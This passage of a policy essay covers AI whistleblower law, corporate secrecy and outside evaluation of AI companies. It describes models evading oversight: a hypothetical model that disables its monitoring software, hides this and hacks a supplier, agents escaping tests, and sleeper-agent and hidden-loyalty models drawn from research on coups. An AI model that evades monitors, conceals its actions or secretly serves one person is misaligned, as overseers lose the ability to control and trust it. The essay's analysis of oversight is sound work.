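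A U.S. Senate bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, would give AI workers nationwide similar rights. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with three Democrats and two other Republicans. According to Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, it would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, who would have to act in good faith but would not have to prove that anyone broke a law. They could take a warning to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss. A worker who suffered retaliation could get the job back with double the lost pay, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*.

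In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) call the proposal the strongest so far, mainly because it protects reports of a "substantial and specific" danger. Federal courts have applied that standard to government employees for decades without requiring a catastrophe. The three authors write that it is unclear whether current law would have protected an OpenAI employee who had foreseen the Hugging Face breach and warned a government body.

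In June 2026, with the bill still in committee, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Neither version appears to have become law by early December.

Congress could also weaken existing protections through pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. SB 53 expressly gives way to federal pre-emption. A bipartisan House draft would have pre-empted state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that some Democrats feared in October that Republicans would push through an AI bill of their choosing between the November election and the new Congress.

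No such law appears to have passed by early December. Democrats will control both chambers from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state rules to continue, though a federal standard is possible. Pre-emption could hurt whistleblowers even if it left section 1102.5 unchanged. If California could no longer require companies to report incidents, hiding one might become legal again, and an employee who reported it would then have no violation to cite.

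### One hidden incident and six people to tell

Suppose a large AI company in San Francisco is testing a model's coding skills when the model disables its monitoring software, hides this from staff and breaks into a supplier's servers. Nobody is hurt. The security team finds out, and six weeks later an engineer learns that executives have decided to tell nobody outside the company.

The engineer first has to consider whether the company had to report this. The break-in alone probably doesn't count as a critical safety incident, because it injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion of damage. But an incident also counts if a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke the deception. If this incident qualifies, the company is 27 days late in reporting it. The engineer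 needs only reasonable cause to believe that it qualifies.

| Who hears about it | May the company punish the engineer? | May it sue over trade secrets? |
|---|---|---|
| A manager | No | No real basis, since the secret stays inside |
| The board | Probably not | No real basis, since the secret stays inside |
| The state | No | Not if the report is confidential |
| The SEC | No | Not if the report is confidential |
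| An outside evaluator | Probably | Yes, unless the company allowed the disclosure |
| A reporter | Probably | Yes |

Telling a manager is legally simple, but it warns the company, and the manager may report to the executives who made the decision.

It is less clear whether Section 1102.5 covers a report to a director. The section covers reports to people with authority over the employee, which a court would probably read to include the board, though an outside director doesn't directly supervise employees. Covered employees of large developers can also reach the board through SB 53, which requires these companies to have an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the person who reports every month, and share the reports with officers and directors at least every quarter. The board might not hear about the incident until up to three months later.

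Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* explains that the company no longer has to share the report with an officer or director accused in it. But the exception doesn't forbid the company from sharing it anyway. LawAI adds that the law doesn't explicitly bar companies from trying to identify an anonymous employee, which would be easy if only a few people knew about the incident.

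The engineer's safest choice is to report to the state, through either the attorney general or the Office of Emergency Services. The federal immunity would cover any trade secrets in a confidential report. If the company had broken no law, only a covered employee could report a catastrophic risk under SB 53, and the Office of Emergency Services is not among the recipients the law lists for such reports. LawAI warns that a member of Congress may not count as a "federal authority".

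The SEC would be interested mainly if the executives had misled investors, for instance by telling them during a funding round that no model had ever escaped a test. In that case the company could not use a nondisclosure agreement to stop the report, and the engineer might receive up to 30 percent of any fines. If the executives had not misled investors, California law would still protect a report to the SEC about the missed deadline, but the agency would have little reason to act on it.

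No whistleblower law in California protects the engineer for telling an outside evaluator about the incident, even though the evaluator might understand it better than any official would. An employee whose job includes talking to evaluators is protected only by the company's permission. The three researchers OpenAI fired in 2026 disagree with the company about what it had permitted. SB 53 does not protect evaluators from retaliation either, so a company could end its contract with one that passed a warning to the state.

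A reporter can make the incident public within a day, but going to one would give the engineer the least legal protection. SB 53 does not explicitly protect public disclosure even when people are in imminent danger. Before calling anyone, the engineer could show the documents to a lawyer in confidence, which the federal immunity allows if the purpose is to report a suspected violation.

### The trade-secret objection

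LawAI supports stronger protections for whistleblowers but takes seriously AI companies' objection that such protections could expose trade secrets. If the law protected every disclosure about a frontier model, a company could hire a rival's engineer and obtain the rival's model weights or algorithms by calling the disclosure whistleblowing. A public warning about a dangerous capability could also teach criminals or hostile governments how to reproduce it.

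In reply, LawAI proposes limiting who may receive the report rather than what the employee may report. If a law covers a wide range of dangers but protects only disclosures to a secure government office, a competitor gains nothing. Menell's trusted intermediary works in the same way. SB 53 partly follows this approach by exempting covered employees' reports from California's public-records law. Officials must also "strongly consider" trade secrets and cybersecurity before passing a report to another agency.

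This answers most of the objection. A government office can still leak information or be hacked, but companies already accept that risk when they give regulators confidential information about drugs or finances. A warning about a danger to 40 people seems unlikely to threaten a company's secrets more than one about a danger to 60 if both go to the same office.

Even if a warning reaches California's Office of Emergency Services, the office may not be able to act on it. LawAI doubts that the office has clear power to make a company change its behaviour, or that the attorney general has a clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law. A covered employee could report a serious danger through the right channel, and the company could still release the model. The EU's rules would then protect someone who had reported a breach and went to the press, but an employee in California would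 lose protection by doing so.

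## How much secrecy AI companies need, and how to stop it protecting executives

Frontier AI companies have stronger reasons for secrecy than Theranos had. If a rival had stolen the design of the Edison, Theranos would have lost money, but someone who steals an advanced AI model can use it to harm people who have never dealt with the company that built it.

### Theft, misuse and competition

A trained model is mostly a very large set of numbers, called weights, which are expensive to produce but cheap to copy. A thief who has the weights can run the model and remove its safeguards with extra training. The company can't recall the copy or shut it off the way it could block a customer's account. A hostile government might use a stolen model to break into power companies, and a criminal gang might use one for extortion. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews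 for frontier AI safety frameworks*, warn that the theft of weights threatens national security, and that leaks of the unwritten know-how behind a model could too.

Publishing safety findings can be dangerous too. Suppose a tester discovers a prompt that reliably gets a model to help with a biological weapon. If the company publishes it before fixing the model, anyone can use it, and even after the fix it may still work on other companies' models. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that descriptions of safeguards could be used by human attackers and also by a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend.

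Competition is a more ordinary reason for secrecy, but it also affects safety. If a company reveals that it has moved much of its computing power to internal research, its rivals may speed up their own AI research.

Confidentiality can also let outsiders see more. Anthropic and OpenAI gave government testers in Britain and the United States non-public versions of the filters that guard their models. The testers found ways around the filters, and the companies used the findings to strengthen them. The companies would probably have shared much less with testers who were free to publish everything immediately.

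All this justifies strict secrecy about weights, code and methods of attack. It is a much weaker reason to hide how often a company's agents have escaped, once engineers have fixed the flaws that allowed it, and it does not justify hiding a chief executive's actions from the directors.

### The limits of the Apple comparison

Apple hides unreleased products even from much of its own staff, and nothing like the Theranos fraud has come to light there. This is good evidence that strict secrecy doesn't by itself lead to fraud about a product, though Apple has had other scandals, including a 2007 SEC case against two former executives over backdated stock options. But Apple's customers can judge a phone for themselves, and outside auditors check its accounts.

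Customers can judge much of what AI companies sell, as they can with Apple's products. A programmer can soon tell whether a new model writes better code. But no customer can tell whether the company's monitors would catch an agent breaking out of a test, or how the model would respond to a competent terrorist. The public has to rely on the company's word on those questions, as Theranos's patients did. Customers also can't test a model the company hasn't released.

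### Models that only insiders use

Companies use new models internally before they sell them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers an unreleased model, identified only as "Model 2", that was the company's most capable at the time. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic's staff widely used another model, Mythos Preview, late in its development. Anthropic estimated that Mythos Preview increased staff productivity fourfold on average.

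AI companies do sometimes share information about their models with outsiders. Anthropic published test results for Mythos before releasing it, including a large jump in its hacking ability. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let METR examine their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. But the companies did this voluntarily, and another company could decline.

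Internal use matters because a model often has more access inside the company than it will ever have outside. It may write the company's code, run its safety research or generate training data for the next model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development.

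### Exclusive access and hidden loyalties

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) take this worry much further in *AI-Enabled Coups*, arguing that a few people at an AI company or in a government could use advanced AI to seize power, even in a democracy.

Historically, people seizing power have needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and enough refusals could stop them. The corporate cases were similar on a much smaller scale. Sam Bankman-Fried needed Gary Wang and Nishad Singh to change FTX's code, and Elizabeth Holmes needed technicians, including Erika Cheung. If AI systems did all that work, an executive would need fewer accomplices and face fewer potential whistleblowers. There is plenty of evidence that leaders have needed other people's help, but the claim that AI will replace enough of those people is a forecast.

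Insiders could also gain exclusive access to the most capable model and have it plan or hack for them, without the restrictions that apply to customers. This is already partly possible because companies have internal-only models, but there is no public evidence that an executive has secretly used one to gain power. Whether a lead of some months over everyone else would be enough to do so depends on how fast AI improves, which we can only guess.

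A hidden loyalty would be harder to notice, because the model would be trained to serve one person secretly while behaving normally for everyone else, including testers. Experiments suggest this is technically possible. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) describes models trained to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) reports a test in which four teams tried to find a model's hidden objective. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the one that could only send it messages failed.

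Davidson and his co-authors also fear that a secretly loyal model could pass its loyalty on to the models it helps to build. Nobody has publicly documented this at a company, and the idea that a loyal model could lead to a successful coup is entirely a forecast. Still, a company can log who uses its strongest models and how it trains them, and let someone who doesn't answer to the executives read the logs. This basic precaution is cheap and would also help against ordinary misconduct.

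### Separate rules for technical secrets and for conduct

A nondisclosure agreement could list the technical information it protects, such as model weights, training methods and unfixed security flaws. It could also exclude suspected lies to directors, investors or regulators, and breaches of the company's own safety rules. Under such an agreement, Adam Rosendorff could have told Walgreens that Theranos ran most of its tests on other companies' machines, without revealing how Theranos had altered some of them.

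An employee may be unable to give a warning about a model's design without revealing a secret, so employees would still need somewhere confidential to take it. The rule also works only if someone is willing to speak, and at FTX the people who understood the code had helped commit the fraud.

### A recorded reason for every redaction

California already requires developers to describe their redactions in general terms. A stricter rule would make them record a specific reason for each deleted passage and let an outsider compare the reason with the passage. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR read the full report and judged Anthropic's proposed redactions against four criteria.

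At Uber, such a record might have exposed how Joseph Sullivan edited the summary for the new chief executive. He left out that the hackers had taken data, and it is hard to think of an acceptable reason he could have written down.

But a company can mislead readers even when its redactions are proper. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate of just under two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

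The difference mattered because a doubling was Anthropic's own threshold. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's public sentence may well have been true, but readers could not tell from it how close the figure was to a doubling.

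### A board with its own route to staff

Homewood and colleagues observe that directors and senior managers, like the public, may not know whether a company is following its safety rules. A board could hire its own lawyer and a few technical staff, and interview any employee without the chief executive's permission. With these powers, OpenAI's directors could have questioned Jason Kwon before they dismissed Sam Altman over a memo that nobody had checked, and they might have heard about ChatGPT before its launch.

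Directors have to want the information, though. George Shultz, a Theranos director, sided with Elizabeth Holmes when his grandson Tyler, who worked there, told him about problems with its blood tests. Directors also need the power to act on what they learn, which the Theranos board lacked because Holmes controlled most of the shareholder votes.

### Required disclosure of internal deployment

California's SB 53 requires developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Charnock and colleagues object that neither this law nor the EU's code of practice specifies what companies should disclose about the models themselves. They want companies to report what tasks internal models perform, how long they work without human direction, how many changes to training a human expert reviews, and how the company has tested its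 safeguards. The public would get a summary, while regulators and trusted evaluators would get the sensitive details.

They also suggest reporting roughly how many employees can use each internal model and how senior those employees are. If a company reported that only three executives could use its best model, a regulator would know to ask why they had exclusive access.

A similar rule for laboratories would have required Theranos to disclose how many tests it ran on the Edison, which was at most 12. Requiring OpenAI to describe how it monitored its models during tests might have revealed the gap that two employees reportedly warned about before the Hugging Face breach.

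Theranos could still have lied on the form. An official who receives only a company's own account can compare it with earlier ones, but needs an inspector or an insider to find out whether it is true.

### A government whistleblower office

Employees would find it easier to report a danger if one government office could lawfully receive any AI company's secrets, understand them, and order an inspection. Tyler Shultz wrote to New York State in March 2014, but federal inspectors did not examine the Theranos laboratory until about 18 months later. During 2014 and 2015, the company's Edison blood-testing device produced at least 50,000 results that Theranos later voided. An office with laboratory experts and the power to inspect might have prevented many of them.

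Such an office would have to recruit people who understand frontier models, and AI companies can pay them far more. It would also hold secrets from several companies at once, making it a tempting target for spies. In the scenarios that worry Davidson and his co-authors, the person seizing power may be a head of government. If the office answered to that person, staff would need another recipient for their reports, perhaps in the legislature.

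### Outside evaluators with inside access

An embedded evaluator works inside a company for weeks or months, examines internal records and publishes findings. At Theranos, an evaluator with a key card and permission to move around freely could have entered the room with the Edison machines, which Holmes kept off the inspectors' route in 2013.

Even limited outside reviews of AI companies have caught mistakes. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no" when it summarised a staff survey for its February risk report. METR called the evidence in the report inadequate. It still agreed with the company that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence.

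In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give a team of outside evaluators "employee-like access", and Altman promised something similar. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun work. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November and named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

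| | METR at Anthropic | The assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like, for six METR staff | A separate, limited scope for each assessor |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it for some sensitive findings | OpenAI can request it for confidential information |
| Delay | None reported | OpenAI can request it |
| Veto | None | No general veto, but Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models |

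Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's findings, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that the company can still require redactions. The effect depends on how Anthropic uses that power. For METR's November review, Anthropic could redact "any non-public information", which describes nearly everything an evaluator learns inside a company. METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted information. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

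OpenAI's terms are stricter. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot that is "not comparable" to employee-level access. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. The most serious restriction is that Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, since outsiders can't test those models. But the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board does receive the complete findings, so the executives cannot keep them from those directors.

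Apollo Research has six people inside OpenAI for four months. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo says it is essential that it can publicly explain the limits on its work. Under terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If Theranos had hosted an evaluator on these terms, the evaluator couldn't have published Cheung's account of the failed quality checks until it found the records or Holmes agreed to confirm the account.

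If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before they discuss anything of substance, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). That rule protects technical secrets, but the company also learns who wanted to talk. Under such a rule, Cheung might not have had the conversation. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

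Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, welcomes the programme but thinks it falls short of what Altman promised in September. It does fall short, though a first pilot may reasonably start small. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so it is closer to a contractor than an inspector.

### METR's October review of Anthropic

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms. They relied only on the internal version of the August report, and Anthropic could veto or redact anything they wrote. Anthropic made no redactions, and they changed none of their conclusions during its review.

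Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities rather than on the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

Anthropic had left some examples out of the public report. Those examples led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so someone who read only the public report would probably have trusted the monitoring too much. The omission does not prove that Anthropic was protecting its reputation, because detailed examples of what its monitors miss could help an attacker, or a model, evade them. But leaving them out also made the company look better, and readers could not have judged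 which reason mattered more. They learned about the difference only because METR had read both versions and Anthropic let it publish.

### Who pays the evaluator, and who can dismiss it

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR is small, by its own account some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw its access. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR. The October review, published a month after the essay, shows that METR will criticise Anthropic in public despite those ties. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because an AI company can end a voluntary arrangement when the findings become too uncomfortable, whereas a bank cannot dismiss the government's examiners.

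Money creates a similar problem. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot. But Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, although Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). An evaluator with that much at stake has a reason to stay on good terms with its client.

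A company could also cite a narrow assessment as if it were a broad one, as Holmes's lawyers did with the Johns Hopkins evaluation. Embedded evaluators can guard against this by publishing what they asked to see and what the company refused to show them. A law could also guarantee their access and let someone other than the company choose and pay them.
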